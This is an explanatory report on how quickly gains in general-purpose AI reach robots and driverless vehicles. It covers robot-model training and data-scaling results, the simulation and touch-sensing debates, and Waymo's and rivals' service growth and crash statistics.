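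Michael also thinks the link could suddenly become much stronger. A sufficiently capable frontier model might build simulations that reproduce friction and contact accurately, so that robots could learn delicate work with little or no real-world practice. It might also work out the commands a robot needs from existing videos, which show only what people do, or invent a better training method. Any of these could make forecasts based on today's slow collection of robot data too pessimistic.

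She gives two reasons why this might not happen. First, robots may need data that can only be collected slowly in the real world. Coding agents haven't yet dramatically sped up robotics, which is some evidence for this. Second, laboratories might reach very capable robots by scaling up their current methods first, and then help from frontier models would matter little.

Engineers usually adapt a robot's AI to its particular body and install it on the machine. Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects a different approach, which he describes in *Robot-Use Agents*, published on 7 September 2026, days after Astra's release. A language model in a data centre, which he compares to a puppeteer, could control many kinds of robot over the internet, without new sensors, motors or onboard chips. An existing machine might gain new abilities overnight, and each new model could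 improve every connected robot at once.

Isola accepts that robots controlled this way are still much worse than dedicated systems, and that slow responses and unreliability limit them. He claims that AI could spread quickly through existing robots even if no robot becomes the best at its job.

Michael's and Isola's arguments are compatible because they concern different robots. Michael describes laboratories that build their own robot policies, where a new frontier model can make little difference. Isola describes robots that take instructions from a frontier model, and the gains from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 and from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that a new model makes a large difference to these. Astra's release weakened Michael's observation that new models have little effect on robotics, but not her explanation of why existing robot policies benefit so little.

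The remaining disagreement is about how much useful work suits a slow, remote controller. A stationary arm can wait between movements, and Berman and colleagues consider laboratory automation and light manufacturing plausible uses. A humanoid on stairs can't wait, and Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on board, so a robot would probably need a smaller local model in case its connection failed. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movements.

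If Isola is right, the adaptation lag could become very short for robots that are already online. The service lag would shrink less, because somebody would still have to show that the robot rarely fails. One roboticist told ChinaTalk, in *Robots Still Suck* (2025), that solving the robot's brain would be only about 20 per cent of the way to any real impact. The owner would also have to let software outside the building control the machine, and Isola warns that hackers could exploit that connection.

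## Experiments with models trained for robots

Most robotics laboratories train vision-language-action models (VLAs) instead of using a frontier model to control the robot directly. A VLA's developers can change its underlying model or the amount of training data and measure the effect on the robot. This separates two possible sources of progress: better general-purpose models and more data about movement.

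### How developers build a VLA

To train a model for robots, developers start with one that can already answer questions about pictures, such as which bowl on a table holds fruit, and train it on demonstrations. In each demonstration, a person teleoperates a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and operator's commands.

Training then teaches the model to imitate the operator. In the notation of Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, developers adjust the model to maximise the average of

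log π(a | o, C)

where a is the operator's next series of movements, o is what the robot has recently sensed, and C is the instruction. The model π scores well when it gives a high probability to what the operator actually did.

Many VLAs have a separate part that produces movements. In π0.7, an image-and-text model with about 4 billion parameters interprets the scene, and an "action expert" with 860 million parameters turns that interpretation into movement. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps into a series of 50 commands. Most of the robots in the tests carried out 50 commands a second and switched to a new series after 15 or 25 commands. The VLA therefore had to plan only two or three times a second, but frontier models can't yet plan even that often.

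Developers can then specialise the VLA. They fine-tune it on demonstrations of one job, or they apply reinforcement learning to the robot's own attempts.

### RT-2 and a four-month adaptation lag

Google DeepMind introduced the term VLA in July 2023 with *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), which had image-and-text models write robot movements as if they were words. Each movement was a string of eight whole numbers. Three gave the change in the gripper's position, three gave the change in its rotation, one set how far it should open, and one signalled whether the task was finished. Each of the first seven could take 256 values, so if a position number covered a range of 20 centimetres, the arm could move in steps of about 0.8 millimetres.

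In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did no better on familiar tasks than RT-1, a far smaller model trained on the same robot data. But it succeeded about twice as often as RT-1 with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1 on instructions that required information absent from the robot data, such as moving a can to a person wearing glasses.

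Brohan and colleagues also found that a version of RT-2 with 55 billion parameters coped better with unfamiliar situations than one with 5 billion, and that a 5-billion-parameter model with no earlier training on images and text did very poorly. This is good evidence of coupling, but only for recognising objects and interpreting instructions. RT-2 could choose a rock as an improvised hammer, but it learned no new movements from the web data.

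RT-2 also gives a rough estimate of one adaptation lag. Google researchers published PaLM-E, one of its two underlying models, in March 2023, and RT-2 followed four months later. The lag was short partly because thirteen robots had already collected the robot data over 17 months in an office kitchen. A laboratory starting without such data would have needed closer to two years.

### Physical Intelligence's models

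The start-up Physical Intelligence has released a series of VLAs since October 2024. The first, π0, folded laundry and cleared tables, but the company tested it in places that closely matched those in its training data. With π0.5, released in April 2025, the company aimed for "meaningful generalization to entirely new environments". It collected data in about 100 homes, tested the robot in others, and reported that the robot did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes.

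In November 2025 the company added reinforcement learning with π\*0.6. It said this more than doubled successes per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The company introduced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes in March 2026 and π0.7 in April.

Earlier versions needed fine-tuning to do their best on difficult jobs. According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 matched those specialised versions at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes without being fine-tuned for any of them. The developers achieved this partly by labelling each training episode with its speed, its quality and any mistakes. At test time they asked for fast, top-quality work without mistakes, so the model could learn from clumsy attempts without copying them. On one laundry task, adding labelled lower-quality demonstrations improved the model, while adding them without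 labels could make it worse.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robot followed sequences of three to six instructions to tidy objects, use furniture and wipe up spills, and π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. The score is the share of individual instructions completed, so a robot that scores 90 per cent might finish only about half of the six-instruction sequences.

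In the most impressive test, π0.7 folded a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms 80 per cent of the time, although all the folding data came from smaller, lighter robots. Ten experienced teleoperators, who were also new to folding with these arms, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. If other laboratories can repeat this, companies could record skills on cheap robots and use those skills on expensive ones.

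The robot still needed help with longer, unfamiliar jobs. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when just told to, but it could follow a person's spoken-style instructions one step at a time. The developers then used those instructions to train a second model to take the person's place, and it did about as well.

Success rates were often above 90 per cent on familiar tasks and between 60 and 80 per cent on unfamiliar ones. Ai and colleagues say they can't be certain which tasks were truly unfamiliar, because the training data are too large to check. All these results come from the company that sells the model. In the independent CaP-X tests, π0.5 succeeded 13 per cent of the time on tasks with altered instructions or object positions.

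Amelia Michael has observed that many robot policies contain only a small image-and-text model, and π0.7 fits this pattern. Physical Intelligence built it on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which Google had released 13 months earlier. The company may have chosen a small model partly because a larger one would be harder to run fast enough.

### Claims from Google, Figure and NVIDIA

Gemini Robotics is more closely linked to a frontier model, since Google builds it on Gemini. Google DeepMind claims that one model can control two-armed laboratory robots and the humanoid Apollo, and that it can fold origami, pack a lunch box and prepare a salad. Such demonstrations show that a robot can do these tasks, but not how often it succeeds.

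Figure's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, both from early 2025, pair a slow model with a faster policy. Figure said that the slower part of Helix ran seven to nine times a second and the faster part 200 times. In January 2026 Figure presented Helix 02, which adds a third, even faster part for balance, and showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without help. NVIDIA reported a 95 per cent success rate for GR00T 2, which, like Figure's results, comes from the company itself.

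We can't rank these models by their developers' success rates, because each developer chooses its own tasks, robots and scoring rules. A 95 per cent success rate at lifting boxes may be less impressive than 60 per cent at folding shirts.

### Toyota's test of pretraining

Toyota Research Institute ran a more careful comparison to test whether training on many tasks helps a robot learn a new one (TRI LBM Team, 2025, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*). The team pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 of its own tasks. It then fine-tuned them for each test task and compared them with policies trained from scratch on that task alone.

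The comparison covered 1,800 real trials and about 47,000 simulated ones. In the real trials, the evaluators didn't know which policy they were watching, and the policies ran in random order from matching starting positions. Most published robot experiments have far fewer trials and no blinding, so these results deserve more weight than company demonstrations.

Pretraining helped most when conditions changed. On 16 familiar simulated tasks, the pretrained and fine-tuned policy was clearly better than one without pretraining on three tasks under normal conditions and on ten under altered conditions. It was clearly worse on one task under each set of conditions. In one of those two comparisons, the robot didn't move in 89 of 200 trials.

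Pretrained policies also needed less data to learn new tasks. In simulation, a pretrained policy matched a single-task policy with less than 30 per cent as many demonstrations. On a real robot setting a breakfast table, it got further with 15 per cent of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them, and the single-task policy never finished setting the table. Reductions this large would shorten the adaptation lag for each new job, because collecting demonstrations takes people's time.

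Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy did no better overall than single-task policies, and it did worse on real robots under normal conditions. The team later found an error in how it had prepared the data, which may have lowered these scores.

The policies in this study were pretrained only on robot data and weren't built around a large language model. The results therefore support sharing experience between robot tasks, but they aren't evidence that better frontier models lead to better robots.

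### Does more data make robots better?

The Toyota team also varied the amount of pretraining. It trained versions on 25, 50 and 100 per cent of its own tasks, and another on all of them plus the public data, then tested each version on five new simulated tasks. Performance rose with each addition, most clearly when the policy had few demonstrations of the new task. The robot completed too few of these difficult tasks for the team to compare success rates, so the team measured partial progress.

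*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range with real robots. The researchers used videos from cameras worn on people's heads because these are much cheaper than teleoperation. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 powered joints. The VLA learned to predict these movements and was then fine-tuned on robot demonstrations.

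They trained versions on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video. The error in predicting hand movements fell along an almost perfect line:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

L is the error and D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours, so D is evidently in thousands of hours. Each doubling of the data reduces the error by about 0.002.

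Real performance also rose, with the average score on five tasks, including sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe, increasing from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The score gives partial credit, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean the robot completed 71 per cent of its attempts. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because the formula predicts zero error at about 3 million hours. Zheng and colleagues do not extrapolate beyond the range they tested.

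The start-up Generalist AI claims a similar pattern with more data. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects. The company fitted the prediction error on a new task with

L(D) = (D₀/D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movements, and D₀ and α are constants for that task. With this formula, each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same percentage. Blind tests on real robots also showed success rising with the amount of pretraining, but the formula predicts errors in movement, not the share of jobs a robot will finish. Small models with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 7 billion kept improving.

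In April 2026 Generalist presented GEN-1, trained on more than 500,000 hours, and compared it with GEN-0 and a version without pretraining:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns show the effect of pretraining, since the model design is the same in both. For GEN-1, the company roughly doubled the data but also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model, so the figures can't show how much of the gain came from data.

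If accurate, these figures are remarkable given only about an hour of robot data per task. But even a 99 per cent success rate may be too low for a factory. GEN-1 takes 15.5 seconds to pack a phone, so a 1 per cent failure rate would mean about one failure every 26 minutes of continuous work. Generalist says that some jobs need higher reliability and that not every task it tried reached 99 per cent.

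Generalist also says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own data, without starting from someone else's image-and-text model. If this approach outperforms ordinary VLAs, progress in robotics will depend less on frontier models and more on who can record the most physical work.

Robots can use methods developed for language models even when they don't use the models themselves. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes robots picking up a task from one example in the prompt, as chatbots do. Harvey (2026) reported in August, in *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, that a person demonstrates a task for 3 to 12 seconds and the robot immediately attempts it. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this ability well known for text in 2020, which would put the adaptation lag at about six years. However, researchers had shown narrower forms of one-shot learning on robots before GPT-3, so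 the lag depends on how broad the ability has to be.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that robots are about 100,000 years of data behind language models. That is how long he estimates a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama give a similar figure. If a token is three-quarters of a word, a person reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 90,000 years to read them.

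By the same measure, Toyota's 1,700 hours equal ten weeks and Generalist's 500,000 hours equal 57 years. In November 2025 Generalist was collecting 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years.

The calculation assumes that an hour of robot data is as useful for training as an hour of reading and that robots need as many hours as language models do. Both assumptions are doubtful. An hour of video contains far more raw information than an hour of text, though much of it is repetitive, and a VLA starts with what its underlying model learned from text and pictures. The gap is more useful as an illustration of scale than as a forecast.

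Generalist's models keep improving with more data, so they are still limited by data. This contradicts the company's 2025 claim that data no longer limit robotics. The company has shown only that one firm can collect a great deal of data.

Human video is the fastest-growing source of training data. For *EgoDex* (2025), Hoque, Huang and colleagues recorded 829 hours with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks every finger joint. A later shared collection, EgoVerse, has 1,362 hours, according to *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026), and EgoScale has more than 20,000. Most of this growth came from accepting less accurate estimates of hand position.

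Models trained on video still need some robot data. Zheng and colleagues supplemented a large video collection with 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks in matching scenes. The model then needed only one robot demonstration, along with 100 human ones, to fold a shirt successfully 88 per cent of the time. Versions that left out either the large video collection or the matched data failed.

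Robots that learn at work could provide data on a larger scale. A fleet of 120,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 100,000 years of data in one year. Ai and colleagues offer some evidence that such recordings are useful, since π0.7 did worse on every task they checked when they trained it without its predecessors' attempts. Physical Intelligence already works with companies that deploy robots, and those companies could supply more recordings.

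Customers won't employ 120,000 robots until the robots are useful. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering, such as explicit models of geometry and motion, to make robots good enough for paid work, and then learning from the data they collect. He has a commercial interest in this approach because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting robots. However, the approach does let robots start collecting the data a general-purpose model would need before such a model exists.

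### Why simulation works better for walking

Simulated practice is inexpensive, and walking skills learned in simulation transfer well to real robots. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training.

Walking is well suited to training in simulation because engineers know the robot's body in advance and most of the contact is between its feet and the ground. They can vary the friction, weight and slope until real conditions fall within the range the policy was trained on. Success is also easy to score, since the robot has to move in the right direction without falling. If it misplaces a foot slightly, it can correct the error with the next step.

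When a robot handles objects, a simulator must also model the physics of everything the robot touches. It would need the weight, stiffness and friction of a wet glass, and for a shirt it would have to predict how the cloth folds. Small errors matter more because a slight slip can end the task. The Toyota team notes that the outcomes of handling tasks are sensitive to subtle variations. In two of the team's tasks, turning a mug upright and placing a kiwi fruit, the robot succeeded more often in reality than in simulation. A time limit probably explains the mug result, but the team had no explanation for the kiwi result.

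Simulation can still supplement real demonstrations. NVIDIA said in March 2025 that it had generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours, and that adding them to real data improved GR00T N1's performance by 40 per cent. The gain depends on the simulator's quality, and no company has yet shown that simulated demonstrations can fully replace real ones.

### Does dexterity need touch?

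Rodney Brooks thinks most of these efforts are collecting the wrong data. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that people handle objects largely by touch, which video doesn't record. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that detect light pressure and vibration, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He cites an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, even though they could see it clearly.

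Brooks adds that earlier successes in speech and image recognition relied on decades of work on how to capture and prepare sound and pictures. Engineers have no comparable body of work on touch, so he doubts that a larger network can make up for the gap. He, too, has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

EgoScale is the best evidence so far against Brooks's argument. Its robot separated single playing cards from a deck and used a syringe, guided only by cameras and the positions of its own joints. Wrist cameras can reveal some of what touch would, such as a card bending under a finger. These results show that the argument is too strong if it means that no dexterous skill can be learned from video.

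The failures give his view more support. In the tests with one robot demonstration, the robot unscrewed water bottles only 55 per cent of the time, and its typical mistake was losing its grip after the cap came off. Touch sensors might detect such a slip before a camera could.

Some researchers now accept that touch is worth recording. *Ego2Real* (November 2026) describes learning two-handed skills from first-person demonstrations with both video and touch data. Researchers could settle the disagreement over touch data by training the same robot hand on the same demonstrations with and without touch readings, then comparing how often it drops things. If the difference stays small as the amount of video grows, companies can continue with cameras. Otherwise, much of the video they are now collecting will be less useful for delicate work, and they will need new sensors for both people and robots.

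## Driverless cars and trucks

A driverless vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes with nobody on board to take over. It doesn't need hands or a sense of touch, so developers avoided the hardest problems in handling objects. But they had to show that their vehicles worked on public roads, where a mistake can kill someone. Engineers have demonstrated driverless vehicles in public since 2004, long enough to estimate the adaptation, service and spread lags at least roughly.

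### From a desert race to paid rides

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised three races for driverless vehicles. In the first, in March 2004, no vehicle got further than about 7 miles along a desert course of about 140. Five vehicles finished a similar race 19 months later, and in November 2007 six completed a course through mock city streets shared with human-driven cars. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its own project in 2009, which became the company Waymo in 2016.

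Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020 (Auto.cz, *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*). The Phoenix service was the first regular one of its kind.

| Earlier step | Date | Years until public driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles finish DARPA's desert race | October 2005 | 15 |
| Vehicles finish DARPA's city race | November 2007 | 13 |
| Google starts its project | Early 2009 | Nearly 12 |
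| A passenger rides alone in a Google car on public roads | October 2015 | 5 |
| Waymo begins regular tests with nobody at the wheel | November 2017 | 3 |

The service lag was therefore about 13 years from the city race, or 5 years from the first ride with a lone passenger. The race took place on a closed military base, so it didn't show that cars could do everything the later service required. The 2015 ride was on ordinary streets in Austin, Texas, but a single trip is weak evidence that a car can drive safely. Waymo began charging for rides in December 2018, but those cars had safety drivers, so treating that date as the start of driverless service would make the lag almost two years too short.

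The adaptation lag is harder to measure here because driving combines many capabilities. One is recognising people in camera images. In 2015, three years after AlexNet, Google researchers published a neural network that could detect pedestrians fast enough for a moving car. Those three years are a rough estimate of the lag for pedestrian detection alone, which Google's cars already did by other means.

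Waymo's public service opened two years before ChatGPT. Like the factory arms and military drones of that time, it came too early to show whether gains from recent general-purpose AI reach software before machines.

### How far driverless taxis have spread

Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023, more than two years after its public launch. Growth then accelerated, and weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling every five months on average, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. eWeek calculated that Waymo could reach a million weekly rides by early 2026 at that rate.

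Waymo was providing more than 500,000 rides a week in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The true number may have been higher. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides that month, or about 357,000 a week. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of more than 2,100 Waymo cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If the rest of a 4,000-car fleet were equally busy, the national total would be about 680,000 rides a week. On either figure, weekly rides have doubled more slowly since April 2025 than before, taking between 12 and 17 months.

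In Waymo's established cities, driverless mileage was nearly flat in the first half of 2026, at about 50 million miles each quarter. The first-quarter figure may be a few million too high, because the total for the end of 2025 seems to leave out Atlanta. Mileage also overstates how much service the cars provide. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger.

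Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 15,000. If its mileage doubled every year, it would take more than ten years to reach a tenth of American driving. The spread lag would then be at least 16 years, though shorter for taxi rides alone.

### Who is on board and who helps from a distance

Waymo had more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities in September 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Its public service runs with no employee on board. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company added that area to its service within a week in late October.

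Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat as a monitor. It removed the monitor from a few cars in January 2026, although observers saw another car following them, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. By 3 September Tesla claimed more than a million miles without a monitor, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). A million miles is less than 0.5% of Waymo's total. In November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offers rides without monitors (IT之家, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*, 2026).

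In China, Baidu's Apollo Go is the closest to Waymo in scale. Baidu (2026) reports 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, or about 246,000 a week. The company also claims a presence in 28 cities, but that total can't be compared with Waymo's 15 because the service varies by city. Its cars carry paying passengers without a driver in Dubai, but in London it was still testing with safety operators in July 2026 and didn't expect public riders until 2027. Its Chinese rival Pony.ai had fewer than 1,000 robotaxis at the end of 2025 and aimed for more than 3,000 in 2026, according to CMC Markets' *BIDU, PONY and WRD*.

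Aurora has run driverless trucks on Texas highways since April 2025. Some carried an observer at a manufacturing partner's request, but FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* describes plans for new trucks without observers. Aurora's trucks passed 100,000 driverless miles in the first six months of service, and the company extended its network to ten routes in February 2026. Trucks on fixed highway routes meet fewer pedestrians than taxis do, but they take much longer to stop when loaded.

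Driverless cars still sometimes get help from people. In an unclear situation, a Waymo car can request help from a remote worker, who suggests a path but doesn't steer. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 such workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Its rival Cruise said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) mentions links between some earlier Tesla rides and remote human drivers. Operators don't routinely publish how often their cars need help per mile, so outsiders can't tell how quickly this need is falling.

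### Are driverless cars safer than people?

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Its 2026 study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same areas. It included only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than the human rate. Based on the 64 crashes in the Waymo sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that reduction is roughly 59 to 75 per cent. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human one, but the sample there was small.

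Waymo's own comparison covers more miles, 271.3 million up to June 2026. Clubic reports that Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. These percentages imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with the 1,026 Waymo expected from human drivers, and about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58. Accounting only for random variation, the confidence intervals for these reductions are about 79 to 84 per cent for all injury crashes and 85 to 99 per cent for serious ones.

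The intervals don't include errors in the human benchmark, which are probably larger. Waymo assumes that the police never hear about 32 per cent of human injury crashes, and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 73 per cent. The benchmark also varies greatly by city, as Waymo's figures up to March 2026 show:

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
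|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | −72% |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | −62% |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 | −79% |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 6.60 | −86% |
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | −90% |

Waymo's rate varies by less than a factor of two between cities, while the benchmark for human drivers varies by more than a factor of three. The size of Waymo's advantage in a city therefore depends mostly on the human benchmark. Still, that benchmark would have to be several times too high to eliminate the advantage.

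Critics quoted by Infobae object that the comparison is between new cars full of sensors and an average fleet that includes old ones, so it may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested this by studying insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the average driver and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

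No other operator has published evidence as strong as Waymo's. Baidu reports one airbag deployment per 14.4 million driverless kilometres, or 0.11 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.06 per million miles counting only airbags in its own cars, and 0.30 counting those in any vehicle in the crash. Baidu doesn't specify which it counts and gives no comparison with human drivers, so the figures aren't enough to tell which company is safer.

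### Why deaths take so long to measure

About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. If driverless cars had the same death rate, r, the chance of no deaths in m miles would be e^(−rm). That chance falls to 5 per cent at m = 3/r, or 250 million miles. A company therefore needs about 250 million miles without a death to show, at the usual standard of evidence, that its cars are safer than average.

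Even one death would increase the number of miles needed to show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars were twice as safe, they would have about six fatal accidents in a billion miles, with one death each, compared with twelve for human drivers. At the human rate, six or fewer deaths would occur by chance just under 5 per cent of the time, so a billion miles would be barely enough to show the difference. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need five years to drive that far, and by then it would have changed its software many times.

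Counting deaths also requires deciding whether to account for fault. In September 2025 a motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to the Arizona news report *Data*. A simple count includes this death, though it reveals little about how well the Waymo drove. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes rural roads and freeways. Serious injuries are common enough to allow an earlier comparison, but a low injury rate can't rule out a rare failure that kills many people at once.

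### What caused the delay

Google's cars learned ordinary driving quickly. By late 2010, less than two years into the project, they had completed ten chosen routes of 100 miles each without the safety driver stepping in. The public service took another ten years. Most of that time went into handling rare situations and gathering evidence that the cars could cope with them, which are hard to separate because the same test miles are used for both. The final stage of gathering evidence took at most three years, the time between Waymo's first regular tests with nobody at the wheel and its public launch.

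Rare situations still limit service. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped to wait for remote staff, who faced a surge of requests. In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides because of problems around construction sites. Weather is a more common obstacle for trucks. Aurora says that bad weather restricted its driverless operations in Texas about 40 per cent of the time in 2025.

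The effect of permits is easier to estimate because rules differ between places. Waymo's paid driverless service in San Francisco started 34 months after its public launch in Phoenix, where state rules were looser. Waymo began driving employees around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel in March 2022, 17 months before California approved the paid service. Permits can therefore explain at most half of the gap, since Waymo also used those 17 months to improve its cars. In Dubai, Baidu started paid rides only two months after getting its driverless test permit.

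Vehicle cost probably matters more for the spread lag than for the service lag. Tesla sells its two-seat Cybercab for $29,990 before taxes, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), but it has driven far fewer driverless miles than Waymo, which uses more expensive sensors. A cheap car isn't enough if the company can't yet show that the car is safe. Production is also a constraint. Late parts and quality checks slowed the assembly of Aurora's trucks in 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026).

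Detailed maps seem to have become a smaller obstacle. Aurora claims its software can build most of a new map after one manual drive. Tesla says it doesn't need such maps, but it operates without monitors in about half as many cities as Waymo, so maps can't be the main obstacle to expansion.

Accidents have put companies out of business, but the industry has kept growing. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise did not fully disclose the dragging to regulators, California suspended its permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Over the two years around the accident, Waymo's weekly rides grew 25-fold. In April 2026, at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan with passengers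 inside. China's industry ministry ordered safety inspections, but Baidu continued to expand abroad.

### Have large models sped up expansion?

Waymo opened service in its first five cities between October 2020 and mid-2025, and in about ten more by autumn 2026. The timing is consistent with large models helping cars handle unfamiliar streets. In October 2024 Waymo researchers presented EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's Gemini, and the company has since said that parts of its driving software draw on Gemini.

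But there are other explanations. Six of the ten newer cities are in Texas or Florida, where snow is rare and state law gives cities little power to block driverless cars. Waymo also raised $16 billion in February 2026, enough to buy many cars and depots. The slower growth in rides over the same period suggests that serving a city at scale has not become easier as quickly as opening in one.

Some companies that started later have moved quickly. Tesla took seven months to get from rides with a monitor to its first rides without one, and the Chinese carmaker Xpeng says it removed the safety operator from behind the wheel in eight months, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*. These intervals cover only the last stage of development. Since 2016, Tesla had been selling cars with hardware it said was sufficient for self-driving, and both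 companies could learn from Waymo's experience.

Waymo's test records would provide better evidence. For each new city, the company could publish how many miles it drove with safety drivers and how often they intervened in the first week. A sudden drop in interventions after a change of model would suggest that the model was responsible, while a steady decline could equally be due to accumulated experience. To isolate the model's effect, Waymo could run the old and new software in identical cars on the same streets, in a city where it had trained neither.

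### How far the case applies to other machines

Much of the delay seems to have come from public roads. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu put driverless haul trucks into commercial use at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, twelve years before Waymo's public service. The mine could keep pedestrians and unexpected traffic away, and the trucks repeated the same few routes. Machines that work in fenced-off areas should therefore have a shorter service lag than taxis, if they can do the job at all. Some machines can also be useful with error rates that would be unacceptable in a car driving near pedestrians. A warehouse robot, for example, may be worth buying even if it drops one box in a thousand.

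Driving was easier than many robot jobs in other ways. Roads have standard markings and rules, while homes have no such rules for where people leave things. Human drivers produce useful data every day, and a car that avoids touching anything has mostly succeeded. A car that can't handle a situation can also usually brake and signal for help, unlike a humanoid on stairs. Robots could therefore take less or more time than the 5 to 13 years that driving took.

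## Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

Factories used robots decades before driverless taxis carried passengers, and most factory robots still use little AI. According to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. They installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, 59 per cent of them in China.

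The stock of industrial robots has more than doubled in seven years, growing by at least 10 per cent a year on average. Growth in 2025 was slightly slower than that, so there is no sign yet that general-purpose AI has sped up their spread. The count also doesn't measure how intelligent the robots are. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three axes of movement, whether or not it has a camera or a neural network.

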